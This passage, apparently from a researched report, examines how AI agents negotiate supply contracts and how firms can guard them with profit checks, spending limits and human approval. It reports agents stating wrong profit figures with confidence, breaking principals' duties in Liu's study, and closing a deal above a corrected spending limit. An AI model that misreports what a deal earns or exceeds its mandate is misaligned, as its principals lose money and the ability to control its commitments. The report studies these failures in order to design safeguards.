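| Flagship | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 95.4% | 2.98 | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.25 | 96.4% | None |

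The models almost always found a deal, and usually a good one, but they took more than twice as many rounds as the equilibrium. Delay alone reduced the available surplus by between 21% and 34%, depending on the patience figures. Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus before accounting for delay but only 50.8% after, because it took 3.75 rounds on average. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.68 rounds and kept 76.9% after delay.

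How much this matters to a real firm depends on how long a round takes. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu describe their discounted figures as a stress test. But if a manager has to approve every offer, three rounds may take three days, and another customer may buy the goods in the meantime.

Part of the delay came from poor opening offers. When sellers made the first offer, they proposed about 60 units, halfway between the right quantities for the two kinds of buyer, 80 and 40. When buyers made the first offer, they proposed close to the right quantity, but the agents then haggled over the price. When GPT-5.2 did more reasoning before each move, it settled in 2.53 rounds instead of 2.95, with no significant change in the surplus before delay.

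Loss-making deals were concentrated in the two models that do not reason before answering. Such deals made up 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's agreements and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model that does reason first. The two non-reasoning models were also the oldest in the experiment, so the results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

In most cases the agent got the arithmetic wrong but sounded confident. One buyer proposed paying $2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this left "a small profit margin". Its expected revenue was $2,160.63, so it stood to lose about $239. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer this would cover its costs, which were $1,350. Buyers made 79% of the loss-making mistakes, probably because a buyer has to estimate revenue from uncertain demand, while a seller only has to multiply a unit cost by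 a quantity.

### How the models divided the surplus

When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer received 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu then paired the three companies' flagship models with one another in 1,440 more negotiations, all of which ended in agreement.

| Model | Share as buyer against its own copy | Share as buyer against other providers | Share as seller against other providers |
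|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max did well as a buyer against a copy of itself largely because it was a weak seller. As a seller, it tended to add a margin to its cost and wait, while Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. When two flagship models swapped roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points. A firm therefore can't predict its agent's results from practice against a copy of the same agent, and it often won't know which model its counterpart uses.

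The patience figures in the prompt had a larger effect. Buyers received 71% of the surplus when their patience was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but 40% when the figures were reversed. In equilibrium they would have received about 91% and 13%, so the models split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. Buyer type, opening side, patience and model tier together explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Liang and Xu calculate that patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation. The other 85% of the variation includes differences between providers and between repeated runs.

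A firm can give its agent a patience figure that differs from its true patience. Liang and Xu looked for the figure that would earn the most for a firm with a true patience of 0.9. As sellers, all nine models earned the most on average when the prompt gave the true figure. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when it gave a lower one, and GPT-5-mini gained $234 per negotiation this way. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, since Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. The counterpart's prompt also contained the chosen figure, which a real counterpart would have to guess.

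GPT-5.2 bargained more consistently than GPT-4o-mini when Liang and Xu made other changes to the set-up. When they allowed only numerical offers, with no messages, the buyer's share rose from 40% to 64% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 38% to 41% for GPT-5.2. Doubling the retail price had almost the same effects. Removing all mention of patience raised the buyer's share from 20% to 45% for GPT-4o-mini and left it at 39% for GPT-5.2. A firm using GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, could get quite different terms after an apparently harmless edit to its prompt.

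### What the experiment leaves out

Liang and Xu's 19.2% is how often weak models agreed to loss-making contracts without commercial safeguards. A firm using the same model with a working profit check could complete few such contracts or none, so the figure doesn't measure how often companies would sign them.

The task was also easier than real purchasing because the prompts supplied exact costs, prices and demand figures, along with the formulas for combining them. A purchasing department may instead have three cost estimates from different months, a supplier that quotes by the pallet and a contract priced by the unit. Even with exact figures, GPT-4o-mini entered a price per unit in the total payment field of four contracts, which Liang and Xu had to correct.

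Each negotiation was also independent of the others, whereas firms that trade every month can reward a counterpart for reliable delivery or remember a bluff. An agent that wins an extra 5% today may lose its firm the next order. Finally, both walk-away values were zero, so the agents never had to decide whether an offer was better than another supplier's.

### Tests of newer models and other tasks

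Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which Liang and Xu did not test. The agents handled general research tasks and customer-service requests such as refunds and booking changes. Each agent attempted each task five times, and the researchers also tried five rewordings of the instructions.

Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others, and several still did worse when the same request was reworded. The newest models broke rules far less often than older ones, but in customer service every model's most common violation was a wrong amount, such as an incorrect charge or refund. That is worrying for negotiation, which consists of agreeing on amounts. The customer-service results come from only 26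 tasks, none of which involved bargaining.

TERMS-Bench tested bargaining by putting 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each, against a programmed counterpart whose limits the researchers knew. The leading models closed nearly every worthwhile deal, but they differed in how much surplus they obtained and how well they kept to the rules. A supplier of such agents that advertises only their agreement rate leaves out the figures that separate good models from poor ones.

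An agent can exceed its mandate and still make a profitable deal, so compliance needs to be tested separately from profit. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), agents could accept good offers on their own but had to ask about middling ones and refuse the rest. In 30% of situations the principal tightened the limit partway through, and in 10% of scenarios no acceptable deal existed. A simple hand-written program reached the right outcome without breaking a duty in 92% of cases. The 17 language models did so in 6% to 75% of cases, and 48% of all their agreements broke at least one duty.

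That 48% also counts leaks of confidential facts, so it is not comparable with Liang and Xu's 19.2%. Liu's scenarios were consumer disputes and private sales, not contracts between firms, and the programmed counterpart exploited weaknesses more harshly than current AI agents do. All 17 models were ones that anyone can download, some of them very small, and they ran with little or no reasoning before each answer. The results still give a company reason for caution if it plans to run a small model on its own computers to save money.

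Agents follow clearer instructions more reliably, but not always. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace in which consumers' agents trade with each other. When the prompt contained targets and a price restriction, 94.8% of purchases cost no more than 80% of the usual price for their category, compared with 70.7% without them.

### What an error rate means over thousands of contracts

At a loss-making rate of 0.6%, a firm that signs 10,000 contracts can expect about 60 losing ones. That estimate comes from only four loss-making deals among about 720, all of them made by Qwen3-32B, and the data are statistically compatible with anything from about 15 to 140 losing contracts.

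A record of no failures leaves more doubt than it might seem to. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails to follow instructions at a rate of about 3/n has a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure. After n trials without a failure, a firm can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, but not that it is zero.

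| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures possible in 10,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 240 | 1.25% | 125 |
| 720 | 0.42% | 42 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition, so their 100% success rates are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in ten. Liang and Xu's flagship models made no loss-making deals in 720 negotiations against their own copies, but a firm will normally use one model, and each model had only 240 trials, too few to rule out rare failures. Qwen3-Max, for example, made no loss-making deals against itself but made three in 480 negotiations as a seller to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, again about 0.6%.

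The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Running one scenario 1,000 times shows little about how the agent will handle an order in another currency. Pan and colleagues add that test results can become outdated. The firm must retest the affected parts after any change to the model, the prompt or a connected database, so a provider's routine update can invalidate months of testing.

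Errors in use may also cluster. If a firm's records list the wrong cost for a component, every contract for that component is wrong, and the firm could find 500 mistakes with one supplier when it expected 60 scattered ones.

The size of each mistake matters too. One misplaced zero that turns a payment of $1,800 into $18,000 costs $16,200, more than the $14,400 lost on sixty contracts that each lose $240. Rabanser and colleagues report violations separately from their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. A firm may reasonably tolerate many small errors if something else prevents the large ones.

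### How an automatic profit check works

A profit check is an ordinary program that stands between the agent and the counterpart. It works in five steps:

1. The agent enters each offer or acceptance in fixed fields for product, quantity, total payment and delivery date. Nothing in the chat binds the firm.
2. The program takes costs and expected revenue from the firm's own records, not from the agent's account of them.
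3. It calculates the profit.
4. It compares the profit with the firm's walk-away value.
5. It sends the message, returns it to the agent with a reason, or passes it to a person.

The program must check offers as well as acceptances, because a counterpart can immediately accept a bad offer, such as the buyer's offer of $2,400 for goods worth $2,160. Albayaydh and Zhao built a similar program that examines messages before delivery, and it made outcomes less variable for both models they tested.

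With correct records, such a check would have stopped every loss-making deal in Liang and Xu's main experiment. Each firm can run it alone because it needs only that firm's figures. But the threshold should be the firm's walk-away value, not zero.

The following cases show how a check would treat different contracts for the retailer in the earlier example. The retailer's walk-away value is 400 and, according to its records, 40 units bring in 2,400.

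| Contract | Profit the program calculates | Decision | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units for 1,800 | 600 | Accept | A good deal |
| 40 units for 2,100 | 300 | Reject | Worse than no deal |
| 40 units for 1,800, after demand has fallen and the shelf price is only 40 | 600 | Accept | A loss of 200 |
| 40 units for 45 | 2,355 | Accept | The agent entered the price of one unit as the total |
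| 55 units for 1,980 | 495 | Accept | The agent sought the lowest unit price instead of the highest profit |

The check does not detect the fall in demand because the firm's records are out of date. The program could refuse to use figures more than a month old, or it could report how far the shelf price could fall before the deal became unprofitable, which is 45 in this case. A manager who had recently visited a shop might then notice the problem.

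The total of 45 passes because the check rejects only bad deals. An upper limit on plausible profit would catch the error, and the supplier's own check might too. Without either, the retailer may believe it has bought 40 units for 45 while the supplier expects 1,800, and the two firms will have a dispute.

The order for 55 units is the hardest to detect. Its unit price is 36 instead of 45, so if the manager wrote "get the unit price as low as possible", the agent followed the prompt. The data and arithmetic are correct. Only someone who knows what the firm wanted can see that the firm has given up 105 in profit and is storing 15 extra units.

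A check also can't reveal a better deal that the agent never looked for. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes leading models that focused on the current bid and did not investigate other buyers. If a supplier's agent accepts 1,700 when another customer would have paid 1,900, every number in the contract can still pass the check. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, loss-making deals accounted for only 12% of the surplus lost before accounting for delay, while poorly chosen terms accounted for 63% and failed negotiations for 24%. To find such errors, a firm has to compare its agent's results with other offers, past contracts or practice negotiations whose best outcome it knows.

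### Spending limits and human approval

A spending limit restricts the damage from errors that the profit check misses. If the retailer's agent cannot commit more than 2,000 per order, the misplaced zero cannot lead to a contract for 18,000. The firm also needs a limit on total spending, because an agent could place 20 orders of 1,900 in an afternoon. If several agents share a budget, each must reserve money before it makes an offer. Otherwise two agents could both see 20,000 available and each commit 15,000.

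The timing of an agent's check on its spending limit matters as much as the amount of the limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that authorizes an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of talks, the buyer's manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new one. The company's only recourse is then the marketplace's dispute process. The agent could have avoided this by seeking confirmation before the final commitment, and the marketplace could have given the buyer a cooling-off period in which to withdraw.

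A limit written in the prompt works only if the agent obeys it. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. The purchasing system should refuse an order above the limit, whatever the agent says. This prevents forbidden deals but doesn't make the agent better at finding permitted ones. Liu tried both different prompting and a guard written in code on only one model, and neither substantially raised its rate of correct, faithful outcomes.

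Human approval is most useful for errors of purpose, such as the order for 55 units. The firm can set two thresholds so that people do not have to review every contract. The retailer might let its agent accept any contract that earns at least 550, require approval between 400 and 550, and forbid anything below 400. The contract for 55 units earns 495, so it would need a manager's approval. The firm should also require approval for unusual quantities, new suppliers and changed delivery terms, even when the calculated profit is high, because a high figure may itself be a sign of bad data.

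Where to set the thresholds depends on how much staff time the firm can spare. If 2% of 10,000 contracts need approval and each takes ten minutes, reviewing them takes about 33 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours and bring back the delay that automation removed. At an error rate of 0.6%, the reviewer would also approve about 165 sound contracts for every bad one. Pan and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the human causes of failure. A firm can measure its reviewers' attentiveness by adding deliberately faulty contracts to the queue and counting how many they stop.

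The value of using several checks depends on how independent they are. Suppose an agent makes a losing deal in 0.6% of cases and a second check misses one bad deal in ten. About six losing contracts in 10,000 get through if the check's misses are unrelated to what caused the agent's error, but all 60 get through if the check fails on exactly the cases the agent got wrong. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents running on the same model tend to fail together, so a second copy of the negotiating model is a poor reviewer. A manager who relies on the same outdated cost figure as the profit check also adds little protection. The approval form should show the source and date of each important figure, and for large orders the manager should confirm the cost with the people who make or buy the product.

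## How the gains are divided when one side has the better agent

A firm whose agent bargains badly can still gain from a deal. In the example of the supplier and the retailer, any payment between 1,600 and 2,000 for the 40 units leaves both firms at least as well off as they would be under separate pricing. If the retailer has the stronger agent and brings the payment down from 1,800 to 1,650, the supplier's gain falls from 200 to 50.

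A weak agent does more harm when it loses the deal or picks the wrong terms. If the talks fail, the firms lose the whole surplus of 400. If the supplier's agent mistakenly holds out for 30 units when 40 is the best quantity, the surplus falls to 300, and the firm with the stronger agent also has less to share.

One agent may be better than another because of its model, its instructions or its data. A large retailer that has quotes from 50 makers of the same product can estimate what the product costs to make. If it works out that the supplier will accept 1,600, and the supplier doesn't know that the retailer would pay 2,000, the retailer's agent can offer 1,610 and wait, which takes very little bargaining skill.

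### A market with strong and weak agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of the model with real people and real goods. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, set up a market for secondhand belongings among 69 of its San Francisco employees. Each employee talked with Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers became the agent's instructions, and each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in a workplace chat program without consulting anyone.

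Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants did not know which market was real until they completed a survey about all four.

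Anthropic compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same seller sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

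Anthropic's calculation treats the effects of the two agents as adding together, which gives the following prices for an identical item:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price compared with a deal between two Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | Same |
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

Two strong agents settle on almost the same price as two weak ones, but the price shifts when one agent is stronger than the other. The estimates may be somewhat too large, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

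Participants also completed about two more deals per market with Opus than with Haiku, compared with an average of five to six deals per participant. Some of those extra deals were probably ones that other participants would otherwise have made. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly fewer deals than the average of the other three markets, so stronger agents did not clearly increase total trade.

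### Whether the weaker side can tell

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. An average near 4 doesn't mean that most deals were fair, since one deal rated 1 and another rated 7 also average 4. But participants were also not significantly more satisfied with their deals when Opus made them.

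Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus's results. The survey was too small to show that people can't tell when their agent is weak, but it does show that the disadvantage was far from obvious. These participants could also compare all four outcomes side by side, whereas a firm sees only the contract its agent signed.

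A firm could make its own comparison by assigning two models at random to similar orders. To have an 80% chance of detecting a price difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly this many contracts with each model:

n = 16 × (s/d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of prices for comparable orders. If s is 10% and the weaker model costs the firm 2%, the firm needs 400 contracts with each model, or 800 in total. A large retailer could collect these within weeks, but a supplier that signs 20 contracts a year would need 40 years. For the supplier in the example, 2% of a payment of 1,800 is 36, or 18% of its gain from the deal.

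### From used bicycles to supply contracts

The percentages in Project Deal do not carry over to trade between firms. Someone selling an old lamp may be happy to get anything for it, so most of the price is surplus and the agents can move it a long way, but a manufacturer has to cover its costs. If the retailer's stronger agent cut the supplier's payment by 12%, from 1,800 to 1,584, the supplier would get less than its minimum of 1,600. With a working profit check, the supplier's agent would refuse, and the retailer would have to offer more or lose the deal.

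The setting was also friendlier than most markets. The participants were coworkers who had volunteered, and one asked for an agent that would not seem like a haggler. Anthropic expects agents to face different incentives when they deal with corporations. On the other hand, the agents acted without human approval, which Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment. A firm that reviews its contracts would catch some of the worst prices.

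Agents made other mistakes because they had poor information about their principals. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel, studied this problem with employees in six offices. Each employee brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes talking to Claude about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. Employees also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

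Firms also differ in how well they can instruct their agents. A company with up-to-date records of its costs, stock and delivery problems can tell its agent which concessions would cost it little. A small supplier whose owner keeps this information in their head may give the same model much poorer instructions.

### A contest between prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest study of instructions, a February 2025 competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. They practiced on the sale of a used lamp and, in a preliminary round, submitted agents to bargain over a table. They then revised their prompts for three final tasks: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Before submitting, they had five days to practice on the lamp sale and a landlord-tenant negotiation, but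 the organizers warned them not to tailor their prompts to the details of either. Every agent met every other agent twice in each task. Across all rounds, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations.

In the chair sale, the agents bargained only over price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The rental and job contracts covered several issues, so the agents could create value by logrolling, or trading concessions on some issues for gains on others. The organizers measured how much value each agent claimed, how much the two sides created together, what impression an agent left on its counterpart, and how many turns it took.

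Vaccaro and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.5, to score every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and on dominance (firmness and advocacy of one's own needs). A prompt could score high on both. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes an agent, "Therapist 2.0", that first built rapport and then used what it had learned to claim value.

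| Trait of the prompt | Chance of a deal | All negotiations, counting failures | Completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Higher | More value for the agent and for the two sides together | Fewer points for the agent when there were several issues, and no clear effect on joint value |
| Dominance | Lower | More value claimed in price negotiations | More value for the agent |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often. They asked more questions, thanked their counterparts more and used more positive language. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

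Warm agents may have earned less per completed deal because they conceded too much, or because they closed deals with difficult counterparts that cold agents lost. Suppose an agent can earn 60 from an easy counterpart and 20 from a difficult one. A warm agent that closes both deals earns 80, an average of 40 per deal. A cold agent that closes only the easy deal averages 60 but earns 20 less in total. The warm agent's average is lower even though it conceded nothing extra to either counterpart.

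Planning also seems to have helped. The agent that earned the most points on the rental and job contracts, which PYMNTS identifies as "NegoMate", followed a fixed procedure before making any offer. It set out its goals, weighed the issues, chose an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, estimated what the counterpart wanted, and compared several strategies. It kept this reasoning hidden from the counterpart. NegoMate ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and left the second-best impression of any agent, so it did not succeed by leaving its counterparts with bad terms. But this is only one agent, and the contest did not test its prompt without the planning.

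The findings on warmth have a similar weakness. Nobody assigned warmth to prompts at random, and the people who wrote friendly prompts may also have written clearer ones. The impression scores came from AI agents and correlated with human ratings at 0.58, so the two shared about a third of their variation. The agents also had no history with each other in any negotiation, while firms in a supply network often deal with each other for years.

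Dependence on one large customer may matter more than any of this. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that warmth may count for less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even when treated badly. In the contest, agents often walked away from ruthless opponents, which limited how much ruthless agents could gain. A parts maker that sells 80% of its output to one car company can't easily walk away.

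### How much instructions matter

The competition found that prompts had large effects, while Project Deal found no significant effect from telling an agent to be aggressive. Aggressive sellers in Project Deal received about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

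Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of instructions. A contestant could spend days refining a prompt that told the agent how to prepare and what to conceal, while an Anthropic employee might say one sentence about driving a hard bargain in a short interview. Dominance also had mixed results in the competition, where it brought better terms but fewer deals. An asking price is an instruction too, so the employees who named high prices may have influenced their results more through the price than through the negotiating style they requested.

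Project Deal also had too few participants to rule out a useful effect of aggressive instructions. Anthropic estimates that aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, but its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. A saving of $3.30 would be larger than the $2.45 that a buyer saved by having Opus. Project Swap provides better evidence because Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. That comparison covers only the instructions Anthropic tried, so an expert's prompt might still do better.

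Two firms using equally good models would still not be equal. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied what happens when different people delegate a negotiation to an agent. Anthropic describes their finding as partly in tension with its own, because people's demographic characteristics and ways of prompting affected how well their agents did. According to Liang and Xu, outcomes in that study still varied substantially between principals. A purchasing department with experienced negotiators can therefore expect some of their skill to carry over to its agents, and a firm without them may not catch up by buying the same software.

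### What savings figures measure

In most commercial use, only the buyer has an agent, so the two sides are less evenly matched than in either experiment. Walmart's automated negotiations with suppliers, for example, began with a trial of software from Pactum. PYMNTS reported that by July 2026 the shipping company Maersk and the telephone company Vodafone were also running AI negotiators at scale, and that the resulting contracts were binding.

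Companies and software vendors tend to judge these systems by the buyer's savings, but a saving alone does not show whether a deal benefited both firms. If the retailer's agent reduces the payment for 40 units from 1,800 to 1,746, the retailer saves 3%, the supplier loses the same amount, and their combined profit does not change.

Better payment terms can look like a saving too. Suppose the supplier borrows at 1% a month while it waits for its 1,800, and the retailer can borrow at a third of that rate. If the retailer's agent wins an extra month to pay, the retailer gains 6 and the supplier loses 18, so the two firms together are 12 worse off. If the retailer instead pays a month earlier, the supplier saves 18 and the retailer loses 6, so a discount of 12 would leave each firm 6 better off. A report that listed only the retailer's price would show the discount as a saving of 12 and leave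 out the 6 that early payment costs the retailer.

Finding out whether suppliers gain requires records of their costs, their walk-away values and what happened to suppliers that refused to deal with the agent. A survey of supplier satisfaction would be cheaper, but Project Deal suggests it could miss a real disadvantage. A vendor that sells agents to buyers has little reason to pay for either the records or the survey.

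A small bargaining advantage is worth more when it is repeated across many contracts, and the losses are harder to notice. Liang and Xu point out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could not previously afford to negotiate with, and that it spreads both gains and systematic errors across many contracts. Suppose a buyer has 5,000 contracts, each with a different supplier and worth 20,000 a year, and its agent obtains prices 1% lower than an evenly matched negotiation would. The buyer gains 1,000,000 a year. Each supplier loses 200, which is probably too little to justify hiring a consultant or complaining.

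### Remedies for unequal agents

A buyer could disclose which model its agent uses, which would warn a supplier that is about to send a small model or a busy sales assistant against a much stronger model. But the supplier can't learn the agent's instructions or data from the model's name, and the models in Liang and Xu's experiments did much better in some roles than in others. The supplier would learn more from the agent's record, such as how its prices compared with those other buyers paid for similar orders. The buyer is unlikely to volunteer that record, though a platform that serves many firms could publish averages. Disclosing the model can also help an attacker who knows tricks that work on it.

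Giving the supplier a comparable agent addresses the problem more directly. Project Deal estimates that replacing a Haiku seller with an Opus seller moved the price from $2.45 below the level for two weak agents to $0.23 above it. Some evidence suggests that equal tools also increase the total surplus. The podcast *AI meets Negotiation Expertise* describes an experiment in which 120 experienced negotiators negotiated simulated business deals. When only one side used a language model, buyers with the model gained 48% more than their counterparts, and sellers with it gained 41% more. When both sides used a model effectively, their joint gains were 84% higher than in negotiations without one.

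These are the researchers' own headline figures, and they are for people using an assistant, not agents acting alone. The 48% compares the two sides of the same negotiation, so it does not show that the side without help lost anything. For example, each side might have earned 50 without a model. If the buyer's model then led to a deal worth 89 to the buyer and 60 to the seller, the gap would be 48%, but both would have gained. In another part of *AI meets Negotiation Expertise*, one speaker says that joint gains rose even though the parties exchanged less information. The speaker suggests that the parties had already used the model to work out each other's interests while preparing.

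Who provides the supplier's agent matters as much as its quality. A buyer could offer one for free, but the supplier would then have to enter its lowest acceptable price into its customer's system. It would be safer for the buyer to help pay for an agent that the supplier or a trade association chooses and runs. The supplier would still need help with the agent's mandate and its own cost records. Even a perfect agent could not give the supplier a second customer, so a supplier with poor alternatives would still get poor terms.

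Firms could also hand the bargaining to a neutral mediator, a program that sets the payment halfway between the limits they report. Skill at haggling would no longer matter, but both firms would still have a reason to exaggerate their limits, and the stronger agent could better judge how far to go without losing the deal. Mediation is more promising for questions such as delivery dates, where a program that knows both firms' priorities can find trades that neither agent would have proposed.

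The firms can reduce the advantage further by leaving less to bargain over, as the memory chip makers did with contracts that let prices follow the market. The supplier and retailer could agree on a formula that ties the unit price to the cost of materials and let their agents settle only quantities and dates. A weak agent could then do little damage on any single order. The formula would apply to every later order, so a small supplier should spend its limited time and legal advice on negotiating it.

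## Sharing forecasts honestly and coordinating a chain of firms

Even if a formula fixes the price, two firms' agents still have to agree on quantities. The supplier often has to prepare before the order arrives, and may need to rent machines or hire a night shift months ahead. The buyer usually knows more than the supplier about how much it will sell, but it has a reason to exaggerate its forecast.

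### Why buyers overstate demand

Suppose a buyer will need either 100 or 200 units, and the supplier considers these equally likely. The supplier must pay 6 for each unit of capacity before it knows the order. It sells each unit for 10, and the buyer makes a margin of 5 on each.

The first 100 units of capacity are safe, since each costs the supplier 6 and earns 10. Each further unit has only a 50% chance of selling, so it earns 5 on average, an expected loss of 1. The supplier therefore builds capacity for 100 units. If demand turns out to be 200, the supplier misses out on 400 in profit and the buyer misses out on 500.

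Now suppose the buyer learns early what it will probably need. It will say 200 if it expects 200, but it can also say 200 if it expects 100, because only the supplier pays for idle capacity. The buyer may even benefit from the extra capacity, since a 5% chance of needing 200 makes another 100 units of capacity worth 25 to it. A buyer that cares only about profit therefore always claims 200, so the supplier learns nothing from the claim and still builds for 100.

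Economists call such a message cheap talk because it costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing, and the receiver cannot verify it. Here, the buyer that really needs 200 units suffers most, because nothing it says can distinguish it from the other buyers.

Forecasts become useless only if lying is very common. The supplier needs a 60% chance of selling an extra unit to cover its cost. Suppose that buyers with high demand always say so, and that buyers with low demand falsely claim high demand a fraction q of the time. Then:

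Chance that a claim of high demand is true = 1/(1 + q)

This probability stays above 60% as long as q is below two thirds. If low-demand buyers lie half the time, for example, the claim is true two thirds of the time, and the supplier does better by believing it.

### Paying to reserve capacity

The supplier can make the claim credible by asking for a nonrefundable fee of 1 for each unit of capacity above 100. A buyer that expects to need 200 pays 100 and gains 500. A buyer that expects to need 100 would pay 100 for capacity worth 25, so it declines. The supplier can infer from the payment that demand is high, so it builds for 200. It then earns 400 from sales of the extra capacity and 100 from the fee, for a total of 500.

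The fee also covers some of the supplier's risk. At even odds, the supplier loses an average of 1 on each extra unit, and the fee brings in the same amount, so the supplier would break even on average even if it learned nothing from the payment.

A fee of 1 is too low if buyers' forecasts vary more widely. Let p be the chance, known only to the buyer, that it will need the extra units. An extra unit earns the two firms 15 if it sells, so it is worth building if 15p is more than 6, which means p above 40%. At a fee of 1, a buyer with p at 25% would still reserve capacity, since it expects to gain 1.25 per unit, and the supplier would lose 2.50 per unit. At a fee of 2, the conditions are:

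Buyer gains from reserving a unit if 5p > 2

Supplier gains from building it if 10p + 2 > 6

Both are true exactly when p is above 40%. The buyer gets a third of the 15 and pays a third of the 6, so it wants extra capacity only when the two firms together should have it. Revenue sharing works on the same principle.

An agent can use such a contract only if its mandate lets it commit money. A small buyer may also have real demand but too little cash to pay in advance. The supplier could then collect the fee through later orders, as long as the buyer owes the fee even if it places none.

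### How people treat forecasts they cannot check

*Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011) tested whether people exaggerate and disbelieve forecasts as much as this theory predicts. In each round, one participant played a manufacturer and another its supplier. In one version, the supplier paid 60 per unit of capacity and sold at 75, and the manufacturer resold at 100. Demand was the sum of two random numbers, one between 100 and 400 that only the manufacturer saw, and one between −75 and 75 that nobody saw. The manufacturer reported a forecast to the supplier, the supplier chose its capacity, and the manufacturer placed its order once demand was known.

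Participants played 100 rounds for real money and earned about $82 on average. They changed partners at random each round and stayed anonymous, so nobody could build a reputation. If participants had cared only about money, the manufacturers' reports would have been unrelated to their forecasts, and the suppliers would have ignored the reports.

Özer and colleagues ran four versions, with high or low capacity costs and high or low uncertainty. In all four, manufacturers with higher forecasts sent higher reports, and suppliers built more capacity when they received higher reports. The effect was smallest when both cost and uncertainty were high. Even then, manufacturers reported 65 more units when their forecast was 100 units higher, and suppliers built 63 more units of capacity when the report was 100 units higher.

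Only eight people played that version. Leider, Keppler and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 90 participants at two universities, over 30 rounds instead of 100, and got similar results (*Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"*). The averages from Cornell University, one of the two sites, show how exaggeration and disbelief combined. The last two columns give the capacity that would have earned the supplier the most on average.

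| Manufacturer's forecast | Average report | Average capacity | Best capacity if the supplier knew the forecast | Best capacity if it ignored reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 156 | 55 | 159 |
| 250 | 287 | 222 | 205 | 159 |
| 400 | 395 | 287 | 355 | 159 |

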